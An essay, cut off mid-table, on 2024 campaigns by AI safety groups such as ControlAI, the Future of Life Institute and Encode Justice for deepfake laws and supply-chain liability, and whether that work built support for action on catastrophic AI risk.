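# AI safety groups' campaigns against deepfakes and election interference in 2024, and whether they built support for action on catastrophic AI risk

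## Who campaigned against deepfakes in 2024, and what they did

In 2024 several AI safety groups, whose main purpose was to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, campaigned for laws against deepfakes. An actors' union, women's rights groups and legislators who had no earlier link to AI safety campaigned alongside them.

These campaigners used "deepfake" to mean an AI-generated voice, image or video of a real person, made without consent, that a reasonable person would take for real, though their definitions varied a little. ControlAI's short policy post *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) excluded satire, memes and parody, and ControlAI added that actors could still license their likenesses. An open letter also titled *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) used a wider definition that covered "grossly misleading" fakes as well as non-consensual ones.

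Catastrophic risk is the danger that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Few voters or legislators had thought much about it by 2024. A bridge issue is a concrete, widely shared concern that a group takes up partly to win allies and credibility for a less familiar one. At least one prominent campaigner, Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, described deepfakes in roughly those terms in a January 2024 interview, which TIME published as *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*.

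### Why early 2024 suited the subject

More than 50 countries held elections in 2024. An endorsement in Dalmia's *Deepfakes, Elections and National Security* (2024) cited that figure to argue that policymakers had focused mostly on existential risks and were already late in responding to deepfakes. Toura's *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy* (2024), an article that ControlAI paid the Scottish magazine *Holyrood* to carry, described incidents that anyone could understand without knowing how AI worked. In October 2023, an audio clip in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the British opposition, seemed to swear at his staff went viral. A month later, the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, seemed to propose delaying Remembrance Sunday in another clip. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters answered phone calls in which a fake President Biden discouraged them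 from voting. The same month, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift drew more than 47 million views before they were removed.

Some people in the field also believed that the press had tired of extinction warnings after 2023, but the evidence for that is thin. ControlAI published a dated list of press coverage that includes a cluster of alarming headlines from October 2023, several based on a claimed one-in-four chance that AI would destroy humanity. Every item from January to April 2024 concerns deepfakes, and a warning about humanity's lack of protection against AI reappears only in May. But such a list reflects what an organisation offered journalists at least as much as what journalists wanted, and ControlAI had by then turned to deepfakes.

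### The organisations

ControlAI is a nonprofit with British and American arms that Andrea Miotti founded and runs. ControlAI's *About Us* gives its purpose as reducing AI's risks to humanity, above all the risk that superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would lead to extinction. Leahy has since become the leader of its work in the United States, according to Miotti. The deepfake campaign was a departure from ControlAI's two earlier campaigns, which both dealt with the most powerful models, according to an early edition of its *Campaign against Deepfakes*. In October 2023 it lobbied the governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit not to endorse responsible scaling policies, the voluntary plans under which companies tie stronger safeguards to more capable models. In November and December it opposed exemptions for foundation models (large general-purpose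 systems) in the European Union's AI Act.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 and headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme large-scale risks. It is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, organised the one-sentence statement of May 2023 in which leading scientists and company heads said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It played a small part in the deepfake campaigns. The organisers of the open letter credited it with helping to prepare or promote the text.

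Encode Justice was a youth movement led by its founder, Sneha Revanur. Unlike the other three groups, it routinely campaigned on AI's present harms, so deepfakes were much closer to its usual work.

### The campaigns in order

ControlAI opened its campaign in December 2023. A headline on its press list from 24 October 2023 reported that voters wanted a ban on deepfakes and thought AI should not be allowed to become smarter than humans, so someone had already polled the public on both subjects. On 11 January 2024 Miotti discussed deepfakes on the British channel Talk TV, and on 17 January Leahy spoke at a fringe event of the World Economic Forum in Davos. The policy post of 31 January cited a poll in which 86% of British respondents supported a ban and 5% opposed it.

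Miotti and Wasil (2024) set out the full proposal in *Combatting deepfakes* on 14 February. They wanted to make it a crime to create or spread a deepfake. They also wanted supply-chain liability, under which model developers, companies that offer models to users and providers of computing power would be liable for negligence if they failed to take reasonable steps against misuse. They reviewed existing law and judged that Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 put duties on social media companies but not on model developers. ControlAI later drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

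At about the same time, ControlAI began publishing the names of British politicians who agreed with it. Its *Campaign Statement* on deepfakes is undated, but the organisers of the open letter wrote on 21 February that a cross-party coalition of British politicians had emerged the week before. The statement, which is a few sentences long, describes deepfakes as non-consensual fakes of real people "created to produce sexual imagery, commit fraud, and undermine democracy", acknowledges that most AI-generated media is harmless, and calls for a ban on deepfakes. ControlAI argued that existing law slowed the sharing of sexual fakes, but that legal liability had to cover production too. The statement does not mention extinction or loss of control.

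ControlAI counted 64 endorsements. The published names are about 40 MPs, 11 peers and 11 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They range from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Danny Kruger and Miriam Cates on the Conservative right. Several, such as Harriet Harman and Jess Phillips, were already well known for their work on women's rights or violence against women. Some, including Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne of Ladyton, later signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* on extinction risk.

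A politician could endorse the campaign by sending an email, which committed them to no further work. ControlAI also invited MPs to table an amendment it had already written, which it thought was the quickest route, or to sponsor a Private Member's Bill, which a member brings forward without the government. The 64 endorsements therefore indicate sympathy with the aim, but are a weak guide to how many politicians would have fought for liability on model developers.

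The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes also began in February 2024, and its website was running by the 21st. Its two main organisers, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, each claimed to have led it. The institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* credits the institute with launching the campaign and describes ControlAI as a supporter, while the final edition of ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* credits ControlAI with having "spearheaded a global coalition". Both organisers agreed that the members came, in ControlAI's words, "chiefly" from "outside the AI risk sphere".

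Apart from the two organisers, the only AI safety body on the published membership list is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The other members include the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Equality Now, the Women's Media Center, the children's charity Plan International, WAVE, Encode Justice, Christian Partnership and the Alliance to Counter Crime Online. The actor Ashley Judd and the psychologist Steven Pinker also gave their support, Judd speaking about pornography and Pinker about fraud and democracy.

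On 21 February came the open letter. Its lead author was Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had written about extinction risk for some years. The signatories, according to PR Newswire's *More Than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter* (2024), wanted new laws to do three things:

- make all deepfake child pornography a crime, even when the children in it are fictional;
- set criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or knowingly helps them to spread;
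- require software developers and distributors to prevent their audio and visual products from making harmful deepfakes, and hold them liable if their preventive measures are too easy to get round.

Critch and his colleagues added that such laws need not be very burdensome if they are well designed. They also encouraged device makers and media companies to adopt tamper-proof digital seals for authentic photographs and video.

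The open letter gained signatures quickly at first. Its press release listed more than 300, and Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation* reported over 440 within days. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) put the count above 850 by 23 February. Growth then slowed sharply, and by January 2026 the letter had 1,655 signatures, less than double the 23 February count.

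The best-known signers came from different fields. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had both endorsed the 2023 call for a pause. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked its internal research, was known for her involvement in social media issues, and the politician Andrew Yang for his part in American electoral politics. Pinker, Gary Marcus and Revanur also signed, and The Decoder's *AI researchers' open letter demands action on deepfakes before they destroy democracy* also names the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier. The version of the press release in VKTR's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* (2024) adds Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, who works on bias and other present harms. Most of the quoted support came from people concerned with present harms. Buolamwini wrote about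 the humiliation of women and girls, and Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative wrote about child abuse material.

The safety groups mostly helped to organise and promote the letter. Insurance Journal (2024) credited Critch with putting it together, and according to the release, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab helped prepare or promote it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI promoted it by email. A company that Jaan Tallinn funds owns the website that hosted it. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on existential risk, also signed the letter.

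ControlAI's influence may have gone further than the email campaigns. The letter shares the title of ControlAI's January post, a central phrase, that governments must "impose obligations throughout the supply chain", and the comparison with the law on malware and child abuse material. Whoever drafted these words first, the letter and the ControlAI campaign proposed the same policy. Unlike the statement that British legislators endorsed, Critch's text opened by recalling that many experts had warned of "significant harm to humanity" from AI, and argued that the ability to imitate real people makes the technology's effects worse. A careful reader could have inferred from this that the organisers' larger worry was the harm AI might do to humanity.

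On 29 February Kevin Stewart, a Scottish National Party member of the Scottish Parliament who had signed the deepfake statement, lodged a motion titled *ControlAI Campaign* (Stewart 2024). It expressed concern about sexual deepfakes, identity fraud and the disruption of elections, and called on the British government to consider making deepfakes a crime and holding developers and service providers liable for negligence. Eighteen colleagues supported it, none of them a Conservative. On 26 March Pauline McNeill of Scottish Labour lodged another motion in support of ControlAI's aims, *Deepfakes and Intimate Image-based Abuse* (McNeill 2024), which covered only the abuse of women. Twenty-two colleagues supported it, including two Conservatives. Both motions later fell. The difference in support is too small to prove much, and the second motion may simply have benefited from the first, but it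 is consistent with sexual abuse being an easier subject on which to cross party lines.

On the day McNeill lodged hers, a parliamentary group on AI met in the House of Lords to hear evidence about deepfakes and democracy. APPG AI's *Citizen Participation in AI! Navigating Disinformation and Deep Fakes* (2024) lists among the witnesses Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research body concerned with the risks of the most capable models, Gina Neff of Cambridge University, and Sophie Murphy Byrne of Logically, a company that tracks disinformation. This was ordinary expert testimony and not part of the campaign for a ban.

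In the United States the Future of Life Institute worked mainly on legislation. In May it published a paper on amending the deepfake bills then before Congress, followed on 31 May by a comparison of the leading bills. Its study dated 22 February examined how European states could use a directive on violence against women to make companies criminally liable for pornographic deepfakes. Tegmark interviewed Christian Nunes of the National Organization for Women about how deepfakes affect women. On 30 April Hamza Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the institute, published an opinion article in *The Hill* headlined "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe". The catastrophe he described was the collapse of political order or national security through deception, rather than an AI system escaping control.

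ControlAI says its own campaign ended in June 2024, but the American coalition kept recruiting. The Scottish singer Annie Lennox and the musicians' nonprofit Artist Rights Alliance joined on 2 August, as Cumming (2024) announced in *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign*. Lennox, who had founded a charity for marginalised women and girls, called deepfakes a "new, rapidly expanding frontier of sexual abuse" and wanted the companies behind the models to be held accountable. Jen Jacobsen, the alliance's director, was concerned with artists' livelihoods. Her organisation had recently gathered more than 200 musicians, including Billie Eilish, for its own appeal to AI companies.

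### How much of this was about elections

The safety groups nearly always presented sexual imagery, fraud and elections together, but elections had the smallest share of their concrete demands. None of the open letter's three demands mentions voting, while one is devoted to child pornography. Of the eight reasons Critch and his colleagues gave for signing, one is elections and a closely related one is "mass confusion" about what is real. Miotti and Wasil discussed voter manipulation and national security at length, but the safeguards they wanted from model developers concerned sexual material, fraud and illegal images in training data. Their general ban would have covered a fake speech by a candidate, but developers would have had no specific duty to prevent one. No organisation on the coalition's published list exists to protect elections or voting rights.

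The report that campaigners relied on also found that pornography made up 98% of deepfake videos online and that 99% of the people targeted in it were women. The 98% figure leaves out audio fakes like the New Hampshire call and doesn't measure how much damage each video does. The claim that deepfake fraud rose by 3,000% deserves more caution because it comes from Onfido, a firm that sells identity checks. The letter's press release also confused two of the letter's statistics. It reported a 400% rise in all deepfakes between 2019 and 2023, but the letter gives a 550% rise for that period and a 400% rise in sexual deepfakes in a single year.

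Elections mattered more to the campaigns' timing and publicity than to their demands. ControlAI and Critch both reminded readers that half the world's population would soon face elections, which gave legislators a reason to act in 2024. The Decoder's headline presented one letter as a plea to save democracy, although the letter's first demand concerned child abuse. The danger to elections proved limited, at least in Britain. After the vote there, Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute told PoliticsHome that there was no evidence AI had affected the result.

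Groups outside AI safety did campaign about elections alone, and they addressed different people than the AI safety groups did. Accountable Tech, an American organisation that campaigns against the power of social media companies, led a coalition of 40 groups under the name No Deepfakes for Democracy. Juarez (2024) wrote in *The Rising Threat of Deepfakes* on 18 October that more than ten viral deepfakes about the American election had reached over 140 million viewers since January. The coalition wanted platforms to detect and moderate such material, label all political content made with AI, and cooperate with researchers. It did not call for criminal laws or for making model developers liable.

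In Britain, the think tank Demos organised an open letter asking the political parties to agree on how they would use generative AI. Demos cited a poll in which 61% of people were concerned about AI-generated content at the coming general election. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge signed the letter on 29 April (*A cross-party agreement on the responsible use of generative AI in elections*, 2024). American legislators had their own election bills. *Lawmakers declare war on deepfakes* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported in January that state legislatures were moving ahead of Congress, and Politico Pro (2024) described state bills alongside a federal proposal, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act.

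| Date in 2024 | Campaign text | Harms it covered | Who would have had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Miotti and Wasil, for ControlAI | Sexual imagery, fraud, elections, national security | Creators, model developers, model and computing providers |
| 21 February | Open letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* | Sexual imagery, fraud, elections, performers' work | Creators, spreaders, software developers and distributors |
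| 29 February | Stewart's motion | Sexual imagery, fraud, elections | Creators, model developers, service providers |
| 26 March | McNeill's motion | Sexual imagery | The whole supply chain |
| 29 April | Demos letter | Elections | Political parties |
| 2 August | Lennox and the Artist Rights Alliance, in Cumming | Sexual imagery, artists' livelihoods | Creators, distributors, AI companies |
| 18 October | Accountable Tech's coalition, in Juarez | Elections | Social media platforms |

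CivAI, an American nonprofit that builds interactive demonstrations of AI misuse, is a borderline case. It showed election officials how convincing fakes had become, which was more directly about elections than anything ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute did. But CivAI was training officials rather than campaigning for a ban, and it is not among the coalition's published members or the organisations thanked in the letter. Its work therefore belongs with the efforts to prepare for election deepfakes rather than with the safety groups' alliance.

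## The case for starting with deepfakes

Connor Leahy made the argument most openly. Shortly before he arrived in Davos in January 2024, he told Billy Perrigo of TIME that politicians should begin by outlawing deepfakes, even though he had feared since 2019 that AI would wipe out humanity. That was the year he ran GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on his laptop and noticed in its barely coherent sentences "a spark of generality" that earlier systems had lacked. By 2024 he thought there might be one, two or five years left to act, and he doubted there were ten.

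Leahy wanted to start with deepfakes partly because nearly everyone could agree that they were bad. He also saw them as a small case of the problem that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people at most intellectual work, would pose on a far larger scale. In both cases someone releases a system that harms other people, and the builder bears none of the damage. Leahy thought it pointless to punish only the users, which he said was what people who profit from deepfakes wanted. The law on child sexual abuse material already punishes those who produce, distribute and host the material as well as those who consume it. He wanted whoever developed, distributed or hosted a deepfake system to pay for the harm it caused and potentially to face criminal charges.

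Perrigo pointed out that people often cannot tell from an image which system made it, so a court might struggle to connect the harm to a developer. Leahy replied that the authorities did not have to catch every offender. A researcher who had built a better deepfake tool risked nothing by posting it online, he said, and even an occasional prosecution would make doing so risky.

Leahy expected liability to spread from deepfakes to the rest of AI. But when Perrigo asked for a policy on AGI itself, Leahy proposed a "compute cap", an international agreement not to build computers above a certain size or run AI experiments that use more than a certain amount of computing power. He called the cap and the deepfake law "first steps", not long-term solutions. TIME's readers learned of both demands at once, which is evidence against the charge that the campaigners hid their purpose. However, the statement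 that British legislators signed contained only the milder demand, for a deepfake law.

### What a first step could achieve

The most direct benefit would be a legal precedent. Once a parliament has accepted that a model's maker is responsible for what others do with it, campaigners for later laws can build on that principle instead of arguing for it again. Miotti and Wasil ended their policy paper with this argument, calling deepfakes one of the first clear cases in which fast-improving AI threatened people and saying that legislators could use the occasion to set up "guardrails and processes" against later threats from AI. In the same paragraph they referred readers to two of their earlier papers, one on extinction risk and one on a treaty for a global compute cap.

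For the precedent to serve that purpose, the law would have to apply to developers as well as to the people who make or post fakes. It would also have to state the duty in general terms, because a rule that image generators must refuse to make fake nudes of people would not cover a model that can write malware.

Campaigning on deepfakes could also bring allies. The coalition included a union and women's organisations, which had their own members and contacts and could speak from experience. Ashley Judd, for example, described herself as a victim of non-consensual deepfakes. Such allies would help on catastrophic risk only if their reasons for joining extended beyond deepfakes. An actors' union that fears for its members' voices has no obvious reason to lobby about loss of control, but it might well do so if it had also concluded that AI companies should have to prove their products safe,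 and if campaigners approached it again.

ControlAI also stood to gain credibility with legislators. It had prepared a draft bill with help from parliamentary lawyers, and it offered any member who would sponsor the bill the role of "Parliamentary Deepfakes Champion". A politician who has had useful help on a popular cause has a reason to accept another meeting. Leahy told Perrigo that he had been pleasantly surprised by how many people reasoned well about AI once someone had explained the problem, and if he was right, such meetings would be very valuable. The benefit would depend on those politicians keeping their seats, remembering who had helped, and seeing ControlAI as a group that understood AI in general rather than one concerned with intimate images.

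Finally, success would prove that governments can restrain AI companies. Perrigo summed up Leahy's view by writing that politicians who got to grips with deepfakes "might just stand a chance" with AGI. To prove this, a law would have to make companies change what they build or release. Leahy worried about laws of merely "symbolic value", and a symbolic deepfake law could be worse than none, since legislators could cite it as evidence that they had dealt with AI. If governments could not restrain companies over something that almost everybody disliked, a compute cap would look unlikely.

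Even a failed campaign could bring allies and standing. The precedent and the proof required a strong law and time, which Leahy thought was short. If a deepfake law took two years to pass and the courts took another two to settle its meaning, the precedent could arrive after the danger. Leahy would presumably answer that he was asking for the compute cap at the same time, so nothing had to wait for the deepfake law. That answer fits what he said in the interview, but it fits less well with ControlAI's lobbying in the first half of 2024, which concentrated on deepfakes.

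### How popular the idea was

Polls supported Leahy's claim that the position was popular. ControlAI reported that 82% of people in Spain, 77% in France and 74% in Italy supported a ban on deepfakes, compared with 86% in Britain. In the United States, 77% supported regulation, a milder proposal, so the American result is not comparable with the European ones.

On its *Combatting Deepfakes* page, the Future of Life Institute attributed the American figure to the Pew Research Center but gave neither the date nor the wording of the question. ControlAI names no pollster for the European figures on its campaign page. Without the wording, it is hard to know whether respondents had developers in mind or only the people who make the fakes. People can oppose deepfakes without having any opinion about computing providers.

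*US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* (Cumming 2024) reported later American polls in which 84% of respondents thought companies should be liable if their models generated fake political content, and 4% disagreed. Legislation to make them liable was supported by 70% and opposed by 13%. Support differed little between Democrats (74%) and Republicans (71%), and was 63% among independents. Two-thirds would have held the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs liable for the deceptive use of its model in the New Hampshire primary, and 14% would not. Cumming did not name the pollsters either, and respondents tend to agree with questions about fake political content. Still, these results are better evidence of support for supply-chain liability than ControlAI's, because they concern the companies directly. Cumming also quoted two members of the House, the Republican LaTurner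 and the Democrat Morelle, who wanted developers to be liable.

None of these figures concerns catastrophic risk, and a voter who would make ElevenLabs pay for a fake phone call may or may not support a limit on the size of computers.

### Supply-chain liability, link by link

Miotti and Wasil noted that a few groups build the models and a few companies supply the computing power, while billions of people can use the results. They inferred that the law should focus mainly on the developers and computing suppliers, because there are far fewer of them to supervise.

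People who create or spread deepfakes are the largest group in the chain. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, creating or spreading one would be a crime, and the person depicted could sue for damages. Britain's Online Safety Act already allowed fines of up to 10% of global revenue for social media companies. But a fake can reach hundreds of thousands of people before a platform removes it, so Miotti and Wasil also targeted those further up the chain.

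Model developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and the makers of specialised face-swapping tools, come next. To escape liability for negligence, a developer could weaken its model's ability to produce sexual or fraudulent fakes, or train it to refuse requests for them, and would have to show that users could not easily get round these measures. Miotti and Wasil compared this to the rule that satellite-navigation chips must stop working above certain speeds, so that nobody can use them in weapons. Developers would also have to guarantee that their training data contained nothing illegal. Researchers had found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large image collection used to train Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. The organisation behind LAION-5B withdrew it voluntarily, and Miotti and Wasil wanted the law to require such care.

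Model providers, or hosts, offer a finished model to the public. Some keep it on their own servers and give customers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests and receive results. These providers can check accounts, log and filter requests, and shut out abusers. Others let anyone download the model, as DeepFaceLab did with its face-swapping software, and then cannot control how people use it. Providers would have to monitor use and restrict malicious users, and one measure Miotti and Wasil listed was to offer access only through an API that the provider can withdraw. This would in effect forbid releasing the model for download.

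Computing providers, which rent out the machines that models run on, would have a duty like that of banks, which must verify customers and report suspicious transactions. Miotti and Wasil illustrated this duty with Civitai. By their account, the company had built a dataset containing child sexual material while using Amazon's computers. It lost computing support only after outside researchers found the material. But according to the headline of the article they cite, OctoML was the company that ended its partnership with Civitai, so the case shows less about Amazon than they suggest.

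Under a negligence standard, a toolmaker's liability would depend on its precautions rather than its intentions. A British bill then before Parliament would instead have punished people who made equipment intending it for the creation of intimate images without consent. Miotti and Wasil objected that a toolmaker could simply claim to be helping people edit pictures with consent, even if hardly any of its customers did so.

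The Future of Life Institute's *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024) applied the same reasoning to bills in Congress. The NO AI FRAUD Act would have imposed damages on anyone offering a "personalized cloning service", but only if cloning people was the service's primary purpose, so it would not have covered general image or voice models. The institute's lawyers wanted to cover any technology that could produce a replica of a particular person "without extraordinary effort". They also wanted damages to start at $50,000 per person harmed instead of per violation, because publishing one tool might otherwise count as a single violation however many fakes people made with it. They proposed the same effort test for the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right in their own likeness.

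For the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, the institute recommended a different test. A victim could sue a developer or provider if someone had used its system to make the image and the company had "intentionally or negligently failed to implement reasonable measures" against that use. A company that had taken every reasonable precaution, but whose model could still clone a voice with little effort, would be liable under the first test but not the second. The institute recommended both tests in the same document.

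The institute also had a partial answer to Perrigo's question about tracing. Its lawyers wanted generative models to embed their name, version and developer in every output, so that a victim could find the company responsible. But the lawyers acknowledged that people can easily remove disclaimers, and Miotti and Wasil cited Harvard research that found determined users can strip out any watermark, so tracing would work best against careless people.

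In Europe, the institute tried to find a basis for developer liability in a law that legislators had already agreed. In *Disrupting the Deepfake Pipeline in Europe*, Tsalidis (2024) examined a directive on violence against women that would make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes where serious harm was likely, and a separate crime to aid or abet publication. She argued that developers who advertise a model's ability to make such images could count as aiding the crime. But some member states do not hold companies criminally liable, and a court would have to accept the broadest reading of the aiding and abetting clause. The European Union adopted the directive in May 2024 (Rigotti, McGlynn and Benning, 2024, *Image-Based Sexual Abuse and EU Law*).

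The exemptions for satire and licensed likenesses followed from the campaigners' definition, since an obvious joke fools nobody and an actor who licenses her likeness has consented. For the United States, Miotti and Wasil relied on copyright and defamation law, where courts already balance restrictions against free speech. They pointed to Supreme Court decisions that protect parody and make it hard for public officials to win defamation cases. Labeling a video as fake would not excuse it, since a woman in a pornographic fake suffers whether or not viewers know it is fake. A judge can apply these exemptions to a finished clip more easily than a developer can, because the developer's model has to accept or refuse a request before anyone knows whether the result is a joke.

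ControlAI and the institute had called supply-chain liability the "only effective way" to stop deepfakes. Others shared part of their analysis. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote that tackling harmful deepfakes would probably require action from every part of the supply chain, including model developers, although it was describing steps companies could take. Dalmia also wanted measures at each stage, but found no evidence that any single policy would be uniquely effective in protecting elections.

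### A faked clip and a dangerous model

Suppose a week before an election someone feeds a candidate's speeches into a voice-cloning service, makes a clip in which she seems to promise a cut in pensions, and posts it on a social network, where thousands of people share it. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, the person who made the clip has committed a crime, and the candidate can sue. People who shared it are also liable, although the open letter would have penalized only those who did so knowingly. The social network has to remove the clip because it is illegal content. The company behind the cloning service has to show that it verified its customers and watched for attempts to imitate people. If it did both, it owes the candidate nothing.

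The model's developer has to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent such imitations. It is unclear which steps would count as reasonable here, because none of the proposal's specific safeguards concerned political speech. The firm that rented out the servers has to show that it made reasonable efforts to detect abuse. If the candidate agreed to the recording, or if it is an obvious comic impression, nobody owes anything.

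Miotti and Wasil used the fake Biden call in New Hampshire as an example. They argued that existing election law might have applied to the caller but would not have applied to any supplier. Under their proposal, a negligent supplier would face a lawsuit, and malicious users would be able to get deepfake technology only through monitored APIs. That last prediction is too strong. They accepted elsewhere in the paper that nobody can withdraw software after people have downloaded it, and a person who clones a voice on a home computer needs neither a host nor rented servers. At first, the proposed duties would have applied mainly to new tools.

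Much of the chain also applies to a general-purpose model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, with the amateur in place of the forger. The host should verify users and cut off suspicious ones, the developer should make the model refuse and show that the refusal is hard to get round, and nobody can take the model back once the public has downloaded it. Miotti and Wasil made one of these connections themselves, citing experts who argued that checks on the customers of computing companies could help governments notice sudden threats from AI. But the rule on training data fits badly, because child abuse images are illegal everywhere in the chain, whereas much of the biology that would make the model dangerous is in textbooks.

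Timing is the larger difficulty. A deepfake leaves a victim who can sue, and other developers learn from each lawsuit what carelessness could cost them. Leahy's point that the law need not catch everyone depends on that repetition. A catastrophe may happen only once, with no earlier case to show developers what they would owe. No company could pay damages on that scale, and there might be no court left to award them. Because a developer can lose at most everything it owns, it has the same financial reason to prevent a disaster costing ten times its value as one costing a thousand times. Liability would still encourage care over smaller accidents, but preventing the worst ones requires a rule that applies before a model is released or trained. Leahy's compute cap would apply that early, but supply-chain liability, in the form the campaigners proposed, mostly would not.

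The most advanced AI also has fewer developers than deepfakes do, which makes it easier to regulate in this respect. Miotti and Wasil wrote of a handful of model developers, but the deepfake tools they described included free face-swapping software, code on GitHub and models shared on a forum for pornographic deepfakes. Police and courts would have to pursue small, often anonymous suppliers. Leahy told TIME that only a very small number of companies could run the most advanced AI experiments, and that all of them were in law-abiding Western countries. He may have been too confident that this would last, but if he was right, regulators would know whom to inspect. Computing providers would also matter much more, because a person can make a deepfake at home but cannot train one of the largest models there. Failure to control deepfakes would therefore be weak evidence that governments could not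 control the most advanced AI.

The analogy fails if no human misuses the model, because every duty in the deepfake proposal assumes a user whom someone should have stopped. Leahy's main fear was an AI system that outcompetes people because its makers cannot control it, and in that case there would be no such user. The danger might even arise inside the company, while engineers were still testing the model. The institute's amendments to the NO FAKES Act would not have applied then, since they covered systems that a company had made available to the public. A precedent from deepfakes would have helped most in arguing that AI developers are responsible for foreseeable harm, and much less in designing a law to prevent loss of control.

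### Deepfakes as a route to catastrophe

Hamza Chaudhry argued in *The Hill* that deepfakes could cause a catastrophe themselves, rather than treating them as practice for a greater danger. He cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 declined to pass on a report of an American nuclear strike because he suspected that it was false. Chaudhry asked readers to imagine the same report arriving with realistic footage of missile launches and many supporting recordings and documents. A missile from Russia can reach the United States within 25 minutes, and one from a submarine can arrive sooner, while tools for verifying such material are unreliable. Leaders who already distrust one another would have to weigh persuasive evidence against a rival's denials. Even if the United States recognized the deception, another nuclear state might not.

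He also applied the argument to biological attacks, where false claims about who released a pathogen could mislead governments, and to forged messages that trick officials into revealing information.

The nuclear example fits the campaign less well than its headline suggests. Footage of a missile launch does not imitate a real person, so the institute's proposed ban on deepfakes would not have covered it. The ban would have covered a cloned voice of a president giving orders, but people prepared to start a war by deception are unlikely to worry about a lawsuit. Chaudhry therefore asked for more than liability. He wanted the most powerful systems, which a handful of companies produce, to be scrutinized for these risks before development and deployment, and he wanted governments to block their release until safeguards were in place. That proposal is much closer to what safety groups wanted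 for catastrophic risk than the open letter's three demands were, because it would impose duties before any harm occurred.

His scenario was hypothetical, but nuclear weapons specialists have since taken the subject seriously. In March 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) introduced an article by Lin describing three imagined crises in which AI distorts leaders' perceptions, contaminates intelligence or confuses signals between nuclear states. It appeared alongside an article by Polina Sinovets on a real case from October 2022, when Russia spread a false story about a "dirty bomb". She argued that the campaign, in which she says Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation, had risked a war between Russia and NATO.

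## The youth advocates' case that present and future harms are one cause

Leahy and Miotti treated a deepfake law as a first step towards rules for more dangerous AI. Sneha Revanur and the other young activists of Encode Justice thought that deepfakes, biased algorithms, lost jobs and uncontrollable AI systems were already parts of one problem, which was that companies and governments could use powerful technology without answering for the results. On that view, a group can campaign on all these harms at once, so it needs no bridge issue and never has to explain why it moved from one harm to another.

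### From bail algorithms to loss of control

Encode Justice began in July 2020, when Revanur was 15, as a single-issue campaign against Proposition 25, a Californian ballot measure. The measure would have confirmed a law replacing cash bail with pretrial risk assessments, algorithms that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a trial or face another arrest. Activists had long complained that bail hurt poor people and communities of colour, according to Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech*, but Revanur decided that the replacement would do too much harm. In November 56% of voters rejected the measure, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). The bail bond industry had forced the referendum to stop the law, so the result is weak evidence of the students' influence.

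The group went on to oppose other government uses of AI. Its members testified before city councils and state legislatures to support restrictions on facial recognition. A North Carolina chapter told the digital rights organisation EFF that it had lobbied the town of Cary to adopt a model law on police surveillance and the state legislature to protect young people's data. By 2023 the group had about 900 active members in 30 countries, and The Hindu reported that they took inspiration from the youth movements on climate and gun control.

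That October Encode Justice put catastrophic risk beside its older concerns in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute to eight members of Congress. The letter began with bias, disinformation and job losses, then moved to chemical weapons and the possibility that people would fail to control AI that surpassed them at most tasks, "with potentially existential consequences". The two organisations wanted a federal agency to license general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems. Developers of advanced systems would have had to show that their systems were fair as well as safe, and independent evaluators would have checked for discrimination and loss of control.

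A single licence covering both present and future harms is the most concrete form the one-cause view has taken. Encode Justice was working with the Future of Life Institute on existential danger four months before the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes began, so its later work on frontier AI (the most capable models) cannot count as a result of that campaign.

### Twenty-two proposals for 2030

On 16 May 2024, days before governments met in Seoul for an AI summit, the group published *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), an agenda for world leaders to carry out by 2030. Revanur, who was 19, wrote it with four colleagues aged 22. Most of its 22 recommendations concerned harms that people were already experiencing or economic changes they could soon expect.

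| Subject | Number of proposals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, disclosure and personal data | 9 | Mandatory disclosure of AI in political advertising; labels on AI output; a right to opt out of embedded chatbots |
| Bias and civil rights | 4 | Public impact assessments, independent audits, redress in court |
| Work | 3 | A global retraining fund; readiness to consider a universal basic income |
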